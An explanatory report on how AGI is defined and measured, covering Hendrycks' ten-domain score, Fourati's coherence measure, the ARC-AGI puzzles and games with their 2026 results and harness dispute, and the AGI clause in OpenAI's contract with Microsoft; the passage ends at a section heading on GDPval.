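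The paper contains no results for real systems, and its three sample profiles are hypothetical. It identifies large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, they also launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to build the necessary tests.

### A single score for AGI

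*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) did score real systems. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its co-authors include Gary Marcus, from the bet in the previous section, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which the designers of most major intelligence tests now draw on. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. If people who do well at one kind of memory test tend to do well at others, researchers attribute this to a shared ability. CHC theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

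Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into ten domains worth 10 points each. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

| Domain | Sample item | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the missing letter in "do_r" | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying several bags | 4 | 10 |
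| On-the-spot reasoning | Decide whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
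| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The biggest gains were in reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing. Neither model earned any of the 4 retrieval points for avoiding invented answers. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

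Both models also scored zero for storing new long-term memories, whether of associations, the gist of a story or exact wording. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a system that cannot keep what it learns starts afresh in every conversation. Developers partly make up for it by giving a model a very long document to work from or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are costly, break down on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context, and make a system look more general than it is.

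DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues could give different results for the same product. Suppose an assistant saves notes after each conversation and consults them the next day. DeepMind's framework is neutral about how memory works and would measure how well the whole system keeps track of information over time. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether the model has the underlying ability, so a strict grader might treat the notes as a "contortion", a workaround for a missing ability. An employer would mostly care whether the assistant remembered, though the distinction would still matter if the notes worked for names and dates but not for a skill that is hard to write down.

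Two markers can also give the same system different scores, because the definition describes tasks and gives examples instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available. Having no fixed questions protects the definition against developers who train on particular ones. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The label "well-educated adult" is also rather misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every domain in the test, so many graduates would presumably score less.

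In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's total of 57 is a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced the model. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, with software that let it work as an agent, but he doubted that it would reach 100 per cent in every domain.

### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could be misleading, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. A system could score 100 per cent in nine domains and 0 per cent in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean would be

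(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90 per cent.

If the tenth domain is memory storage, a system with 90 per cent would have a form of amnesia. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero:

(100 × 100 × … × 100 × 0)^(1/10) = 0 per cent.

Neither figure describes the system well. The table shows what happens as the weak domain improves and the other nine stay at 100. It includes the harmonic mean, which is stricter still and equals ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals.

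| Score in the weak domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes. The geometric mean jumps from 0 to 63 when the weak score rises by a single point, which could result from one lucky answer. After that, the penalty for the weak domain is fairly small, since a system that scores only 10 per cent in one domain still gets 79.

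Which domain is missing also matters. A deaf person who scored 0 in auditory processing and 100 in the other nine domains would have a geometric mean of 0, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Someone who could form no new memories would have the same ten scores in a different order, but would find it far harder to hold a job or live alone. Any formula that treats the ten domains alike would give both people the same overall score.

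### The coherence-based measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single kind of average. He argues that strength in one ability often cannot make up for a serious weakness in another, just as the weakest component can limit a machine. The generalised mean has a setting, p, which controls how far strengths can compensate:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p),

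where s₁ to s_n are the scores in the n domains. It is the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls further, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates the mean for every p between −1 and 1 and averages the results, which is the same as taking the area under the curve and dividing it by 2.

He applied this to the Hendrycks scores, starting from a total of 58 for GPT-5, though Hendrycks and colleagues now give 57.

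| Model | Arithmetic (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's coherence score is about three times GPT-4's, while its arithmetic mean is twice as high, but both models are much further from 100 on the coherence score. Fourati also tried raising only GPT-5's memory score, from 0 to 30. This adds only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from 16 to about 55. By this measure, a developer gains much more from improving the worst domain than from perfecting a good one.

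A model with a zero in one domain should have a geometric mean of 0, but GPT-5 gets 16 because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This keeps the formula from breaking down, and Fourati treats the number as the smallest ability a test could detect. The choice of number has a large effect. If GPT-5's memory score were 1 per cent instead, its geometric mean would be about 39 and its coherence score about 36. A test with a few dozen questions could not reliably distinguish between the two memory scores, so GPT-5's coherence score of 24 is much less precise than it looks.

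The scores also depend on how finely someone divides the abilities. When Fourati took geometric means of the smaller skills within each domain, GPT-5 fell from 60 to almost 0 in auditory processing and from 40 to almost 0 in visual processing. He concludes that the original domain scores were inflated, but GPT-5 earned full marks for transcribing speech. Its auditory score fell because it earned none for rhythm, musical judgement and separating the sounds in words. Finer divisions produce more zeros, and almost any system or person would do badly on a long enough list of skills.

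Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with results on other tests. GPT-5 scores 24 on his measure and has an arithmetic mean of 58, and versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to the 24. For GPT-4, he compares the 7 with a score of about 6 per cent on a different reasoning benchmark. This evidence is weak because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and an easier set of puzzles would have favoured the arithmetic mean. The measure is more useful as a warning that a model's abilities are uneven. Fourati says that no single number can capture general intelligence, and he recommends reporting the arithmetic mean as well.

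### Whether human abilities suit machines

All these totals assume that a machine's abilities divide sensibly into the ten domains. CHC theory groups skills by how they vary together across people, and a machine's skills may group differently. This objection applies less directly to Burnell and colleagues, who also drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. But they too started from human minds.

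The grouping matters because a tester can try only a few tasks from each domain. A score for auditory processing is useful if success on those tasks predicts success on other tasks involving sound, as it often does in people. GPT-5 could transcribe speech but failed tasks about the sounds within words, so its average of 60 per cent is a poor guide to either ability. GPT-4 had full marks for writing and none for recognising letters. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this partly to tokens, the chunks of text that a language model processes instead of individual letters. Almost any adult who can write a clear paragraph about exercise can also complete "do_r". Two models are too few to establish how machine abilities group together, but these scores do not fit the human pattern.

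Researchers could run a factor analysis on AI systems by giving many of them the same tasks, but the result would be hard to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which a variety of AI abilities closely follow the amount of computing used in training. Scores could then rise together because larger models are better at most things, as children's height and vocabulary both rise with age. There are also far fewer independent AI systems than people, since a handful of companies train most of the leading models with similar methods and data.

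Factor analysis is also limited in that it can detect only abilities on which people differ. If every adult passes a task, it contributes nothing to the analysis, and designers of intelligence tests have little reason to include it. Yet a machine may fail exactly these tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by including questions as simple as the one about the glass bottle, and Burnell and colleagues do so by asking for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

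Morris and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that psychological tests designed for people may not be valid for machines. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI, and note that AI has abilities with no human counterpart, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it. They reply that they measure what a system can do, not how it does it. This is a good answer to the objection that a machine must remember or reason as people do. For example, an assistant that correctly recalls last week's meeting has passed that test, whatever mechanism it used.

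This reply does not answer the objection about grouping. A single score for memory is informative only if the system being tested performs similarly across the tasks grouped under memory, and researchers can find this out only by testing it on many of those tasks. Burnell and colleagues accept that nobody has yet established how scores on the faculties relate to performance in practical work. Hendrycks and colleagues are less able to use the reply, because they want to find out whether a system has the underlying human abilities and distrust success that comes from a workaround.

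Neither list provides much evidence about strategic capability. In the Hendrycks score, planning is worth 1 of 100 points, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, is worth 2. GPT-5 earned all 3. The sample planning question asks for a 14-day trip to three European cities, including meeting a friend on certain dates. The flights and dates stay fixed while the system works, whereas the ferry company in the opening section has a rival that responds by cutting its fares. Burnell and colleagues include negotiation, persuasion and deception in social cognition. These skills are closer to what the ferry company needs, but social cognition is one of the areas where they found large gaps in existing tests.

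## How ARC-AGI tests the learning of unfamiliar tasks

A cognitive profile records what a system can do when tested, regardless of how it acquired those abilities. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or training. A Go program may beat every human after millions of practice games but be unable to play anything else. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had.

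If a Spanish speaker learns Portuguese in 150 hours and someone who doesn't know Spanish takes 400 hours to reach the same standard, the Spanish speaker may not be the better learner, because she started with relevant knowledge. Chollet's formula accounts for this. For each task, it divides the difficulty of generalising to new situations by the sum of the learner's prior knowledge and experience, then averages over many tasks. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because it measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that could do certain jobs, and no general method can find those programs. As a practical substitute, Chollet created a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1.

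ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop in 2024, now maintains the series. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that matched the experts in every existing occupation would still not meet this definition if it needed far more practice than a person to learn a new one.

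### The grid puzzles

In one public ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, each example is a pair of coloured grids. The first grid has green lines on a black background. The second is the same, except that the black cells completely enclosed by the lines are yellow. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. Nobody states the rule, so the test-taker has to notice, for instance, that a loop with a gap stays black inside.

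The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic ideas about objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, so a good memory or wide factual knowledge should not help much.

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved roughly 20 per cent of the private puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. Larger language models did little to raise scores. In 2024 competitors reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which adjusts a model during the test. That December, OpenAI's o3-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored over 75 per cent, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. The best models now score 98.5 per cent.

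ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules, which often combine several steps or give a shape a symbolic meaning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people, but the human panel averaged 60 per cent, according to eWeek. OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1 per cent. By the end of the year GPT-5.2 had reached 52.9 per cent at $1.90 per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* compares that cost with the $5 per puzzle that people earned on top of a fee for attending. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026. In ARC Prize's annual competition for open-source systems, the winning score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026.

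Some of this progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize believes that this has happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the test. This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, much of which has been public since 2019, but it doesn't show how much of Gemini's score depended on that training.

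### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 short video games. The public can play 25 of them. ARC Prize keeps the rest private, using 55 to test commercial models and 55 for its competition. It calls the first set "semi-private" because testing a commercial model means sending the games to the developer's servers, where they could leak.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, though many games allow only some of these actions. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player knows which actions are available but not what they do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go".

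ARC Prize says the games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In a public game called cd82, for example, the player has to explore to discover that one key rotates a container and another pours or dips paint. Modelling means working out how the container's direction affects the result. The aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top-left corner, but nothing identifies it as a target, so the player has to infer the goal. The player must then plan a series of turns and dips, and change the plan if the paint ends up in the wrong place.

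The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To rule out lucky wins, ARC Prize required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. It allowed a higher rate for opening levels. In the game ls20, for example, random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts.

### How human players set the baseline

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. Its technical paper gives the number as 486, while its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Everyone was playing each game for the first time. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished every level.

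The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least one person solved each game, not that most people did. People finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did. The private games may be harder or easier than the public ones. The technical paper describes them as significantly more difficult, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder.

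For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the median as its baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains that if four people finished, the baseline is the third-best result. Because the baseline excludes people who got stuck, matching it on every level is a higher standard than matching a typical member of the public, who would often fail to finish.

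On an online forum, momom2 objected that ARC Prize had chosen the games and designed the scoring so that people would score high and AI systems low. This is a fair criticism of the headline comparison between 100 per cent for people and under 1 per cent for AI, but a weaker explanation of the low AI scores. ARC Prize later switched its baseline from the second-best player to the median, which is easier to match, and raised the maximum score per level. Together, these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

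### The scoring formula

The technical paper gives the score for a completed level as

S = min(1.15, h / a)²,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI system took. Suppose the baseline is 24 actions and the system takes 40. Its score is

S = (24 / 40)² = 0.6² = 0.36,

or 36 per cent. It would get 100 per cent for 24 actions and 25 per cent for 48. The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the results. As printed, the formula squares this limit too, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the paper's text and the scoring documentation both set the maximum at 1.15. With 20 actions, the system would therefore get 115 per cent instead of 144.

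Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5. If the system matched the baseline on the first three levels, scored 0.36 on the fourth and never finished the fifth, its score for the game would be

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.36 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 49.6 per cent.

A system that finishes only four of the five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7 per cent, however efficiently it plays them. The final result is the average of the scores for all games.

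To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has taken five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A completed level therefore scores at least 4 per cent, the square of one fifth. A system that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would score 4 per cent overall, so a score below 1 per cent means that the system failed to finish most levels and cannot be explained by the squaring in the formula.

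The formula counts only moves in the game. It excludes the time a system spends thinking between moves and its earlier training, although experience is central to Chollet's definition. A model trained on many similar games could therefore look like a fast learner. Keeping most of the games private reduces this problem, but outsiders cannot easily check whether a developer has trained a model on imitations of the public ones.

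### Scores in 2026

The table gives some of the leading scores on the semi-private games. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of the models it has tested.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score (%) | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | Standard |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 | Standard |
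| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 | Provider Adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 | Not given in the list |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 | Not given in the list |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00 | Provider Adapter |

The list does not name the harness for any model. It gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95 per cent, which matches Astra's result with the Provider Adapter, so the scores for Carbon and Fable 5.2 probably come from that harness too. Neither score should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 needed a provider adapter to achieve its perfect score.

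The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is the fairest measure of progress between March and September, though the conditions changed slightly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to leave notes for their next turn. ARC Prize did not retest six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000. Some of them might have done better with the new prompt, but the change is unlikely to account for a gap of 62 points.

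Recordings of earlier models help explain their low scores. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, testers used AI tools to review 160 recordings and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. The models' most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out the wider rule. In the game cd82, Opus knew by its sixth move that one key rotated the container and another applied paint, but it never connected this with the target pattern. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. For example, GPT-5.5 treated the game ls20 as Breakout, an arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks.

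Winning a level could even reinforce a mistake about how the game works. In the game ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. The mistake did no harm there, but the second level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on the targets.

A model can do well on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and badly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. In November, a small model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on the puzzles and 2.55 per cent on the games. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 and 5.81 per cent. The puzzles supply examples from which to infer a rule, whereas a player of the games has to decide which actions will reveal one. Memory, the subject of the dispute over harnesses, also matters much more in a game with hundreds of moves.

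### What each harness keeps between moves

With the Standard harness, a model receives the current screen and replies with an action and any notes. On its next turn, it can see those notes but not the private reasoning behind its move. If it considered three explanations for a moving block and wrote down only one, it has to work out the other two again.

The Provider Adapter uses memory features from the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the reasoning between moves in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the record becomes too long, a process called compaction condenses it. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so a full record of the game soon exceeds what a model can process at once.

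OpenAI argued for these features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of cd82. No leading model had got beyond the first level with the official harness. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that a fair comparison requires the same set-up for every developer. In September, ARC Prize began reporting results for both harnesses, including the following scores for Astra at each reasoning-effort setting.

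| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Provider Adapter score (%) | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Provider Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter at the lowest setting, but only 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness at the highest. This suggests that Astra's main difficulty was keeping track of what it had learned, and that thinking harder about each move only partly made up for it. Small differences in the table mean little, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter was about 3.7 times as fast and used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

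ARC Prize says the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features designed for it. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. This requirement is debatable because the people in San Francisco kept their own memories from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in this respect. Someone who forgot everything except their notes after each move would probably do badly too, and we would not conclude that they were a poor learner.

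Neither harness contains advice about the games. This matters because an earlier harness from Duke University researchers, developed with three of the public games, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. According to Noqta, a software company's blog, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects software built to solve the benchmark. Retained reasoning and compaction meet that standard, since they are just as useful for writing a long program.

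### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and needed 51.7 per cent fewer actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems, even after the systems learned to finish the games. Leading models tend either to misunderstand a game and fail or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. The systems in a 2025 trial competition did not follow this pattern. The winner scored 12.58 per cent with a neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen and then tried as many of them as it could.

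The result means that Astra needed less experience of each game than the median successful player, but it cost more. Its best run with the Standard harness cost about $475 per game, compared with about $13 for each human attempt, before bonuses. That run also went well over the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans as it played. In s5i5, a game with coloured parts that change length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record the order in which to adjust the parts coloured 8 and 10. It also wrote "9−=(39,4)" to record where to click to shorten a part. In a different game, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the turn, the player's position, whether the player was carrying anything and the direction the player faced.

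ARC Prize has seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. They connect each control to its effect and each effect to a plan, which is the kind of record Opus 4.7 needed in cd82. The notes alone don't prove that Astra used these rules to choose its moves. Its success on later levels is stronger evidence that it did, because a false theory like the one Opus had about clicking would have failed there.

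In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize does not compare these results with the human ones, because the people had no computer tools or scratch pad.

### Why a full score is not AGI

ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but, unlike some people, did not take the 99.9 per cent as a sign that AGI had arrived. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. It also points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

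This is consistent with its definition, which covers any skill a human can acquire. The games test a small sample of those skills. They involve no language, and most people who finish one do so in minutes. The patrols in tu93 follow fixed rules, so a player who has worked out their pattern can rely on it, but could not rely on a business rival to keep to a pattern.

ARC Prize's own competition is another reason not to treat a high score as proof of AGI. In December 2026 the winning entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent on the fully private games, according to Faisal. Entrants build their systems for these games, so that score is not enough to show that the winner is an AGI. ARC Prize tries to avoid this problem on its main leaderboard by testing only general-purpose models. Astra's score is therefore better evidence of general ability, though it still covers only one kind of task.

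The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported in July that ARC Prize was already working on ARC-AGI-4. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version makes further improvements. Neither has an obvious equivalent of completing a game level. A human baseline would also be hard to establish, since ten members of the public can try a new game in an afternoon but cannot be expected to invent something in that time.

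## OpenAI's economic definition, its contract with Microsoft and tests of paid work

ARC Prize designed the games in ARC-AGI-3 only to measure how efficiently a system learns. OpenAI instead defines AGI by useful work: its Charter, a statement of principles first published in 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For several years this definition also had legal consequences, because Microsoft held commercial rights that would have ended, wholly or partly, once OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by October 2025.

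### What each phrase leaves open

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs a person at every step, but it doesn't specify how much human help is allowed. An AI system might prepare a company's accounts unaided but still need an accountant to choose the method and check the figures. Whether it is highly autonomous depends on whether choosing and checking count as part of the work. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by grading autonomy and ability separately. Under the Charter, a very able system could fall short of AGI just because its owner kept people in charge of it.

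"Systems" is plural, so a hundred specialised programs that together covered most jobs might qualify. Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). That is closer to the usual idea of generality, though a company could put the hundred programs behind one interface and call them a single system.

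"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. Many customers would choose a slightly clumsy translation at a hundredth of the usual price, even though the work is worse. The "humans" could be average workers, the best in each trade, or teams with their normal software. If that software includes AI, the standard rises whenever a better model comes out.

Whether an AI system outperforms people at "most" work can depend on whether work is measured by jobs or by pay. Imagine an economy with 60 carers and builders who earn $30,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $80,000 each. Office work makes up 40 per cent of the jobs but 64 per cent of the pay ($3.2 million out of $5 million). An AI system that outperformed people at all the office work and nothing else would be AGI if work is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by jobs.

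"Economically valuable" is also hard to apply because AI can change what work is worth. Suppose the system in this example is so cheap that the market price of office work falls by three quarters. Office work is then worth $0.8 million out of $2.6 million, or 31 per cent. The system would meet the definition at last year's prices but not at this year's, even though its abilities had not declined. Anyone applying the definition would therefore have to choose a date for the prices.

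The Charter has no exemption for physical work, but people often add one. Fortune (2025) paraphrases the definition as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. This version is easier to meet because it excludes manual work and requires only matching human performance. Brockman's description of AGI is also narrower than his company's Charter, since it covers intellectual tasks on a computer.

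### What a declaration of AGI would have changed

Microsoft's involvement began with a $1 billion investment, which OpenAI (2019) announced that July. OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's page about its structure, which VentureBeat quoted, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit would decide when the company had attained AGI, and the licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft would not apply to that system.

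The exclusion suited OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, since it kept an investor from controlling the most powerful technology. It also gave OpenAI a strong bargaining position, because the company would gain financially from declaring AGI, only it could do so, and the definition was vague enough to dispute. According to Fortune, Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

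A profit threshold may have reduced this risk. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on a 2023 agreement, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which was about $100 billion according to the documents. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the threshold was added to the Charter's wording, so a system would have had to meet both conditions. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

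The $100 billion figure comes from The Information's reporting, and the companies' announcements of October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026 do not mention it. The reported wording refers to the ability to generate the profits, which is a weaker condition than having earned them. OpenAI might have used a sales forecast to argue that it met the condition, and Microsoft could have disputed the forecast.

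A profit threshold makes little sense as a description of intelligence, but it is a reasonable contract term because it lets early investors expect their full return before they lose their rights. It also replaces disputes over what counts as "most" work with disputes over money, which lawyers and accountants are better equipped to settle.

### How fixed dates replaced the AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement twice, announcing the changes on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). The table compares the main terms in each announcement with the earlier arrangement.

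| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has achieved AGI | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, subject to verification by an independent expert panel | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Pre-AGI technology only | To 2032, including models developed after AGI | To 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Until AGI | Ended |
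| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Pre-AGI technology only | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Pre-AGI technology only | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030, up to a total cap |

The October 2025 terms made a declaration much less risky for Microsoft, which would have kept the models and products whatever the panel decided. A lot of money still depended on the panel's decision. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* gives Microsoft's reported share of OpenAI's revenue as roughly 20 per cent. At that rate, verification would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue.

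The published terms did not specify how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use. Its role was to verify a declaration by OpenAI, so it could have stopped a premature claim but apparently could not have started the process itself. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, the payments and the exclusivity would have continued.

The same agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power, set well above what developers used to train the leading models of the time. The thresholds were practical because both companies can calculate computing power, though it is a poor measure of intelligence.

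On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They did not give the definition in the statement.

Two months later the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the AGI clause's wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concluded from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. This conclusion is well supported for the payments, which would continue even if OpenAI reached AGI, and for the rights to models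 and products, which now end on a fixed date. It is less certain for the rights to research methods, because the announcement does not mention them.

Altman had already called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, as The Decoder noted. He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later set a target of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would define what that meant at the time. OpenAI still uses the Charter's definition to describe its mission. But OpenAI's *Our structure*, the current version of the page VentureBeat quoted, no longer gives the board the job of deciding when the company has attained AGI.

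### GDPval and the work of professionals

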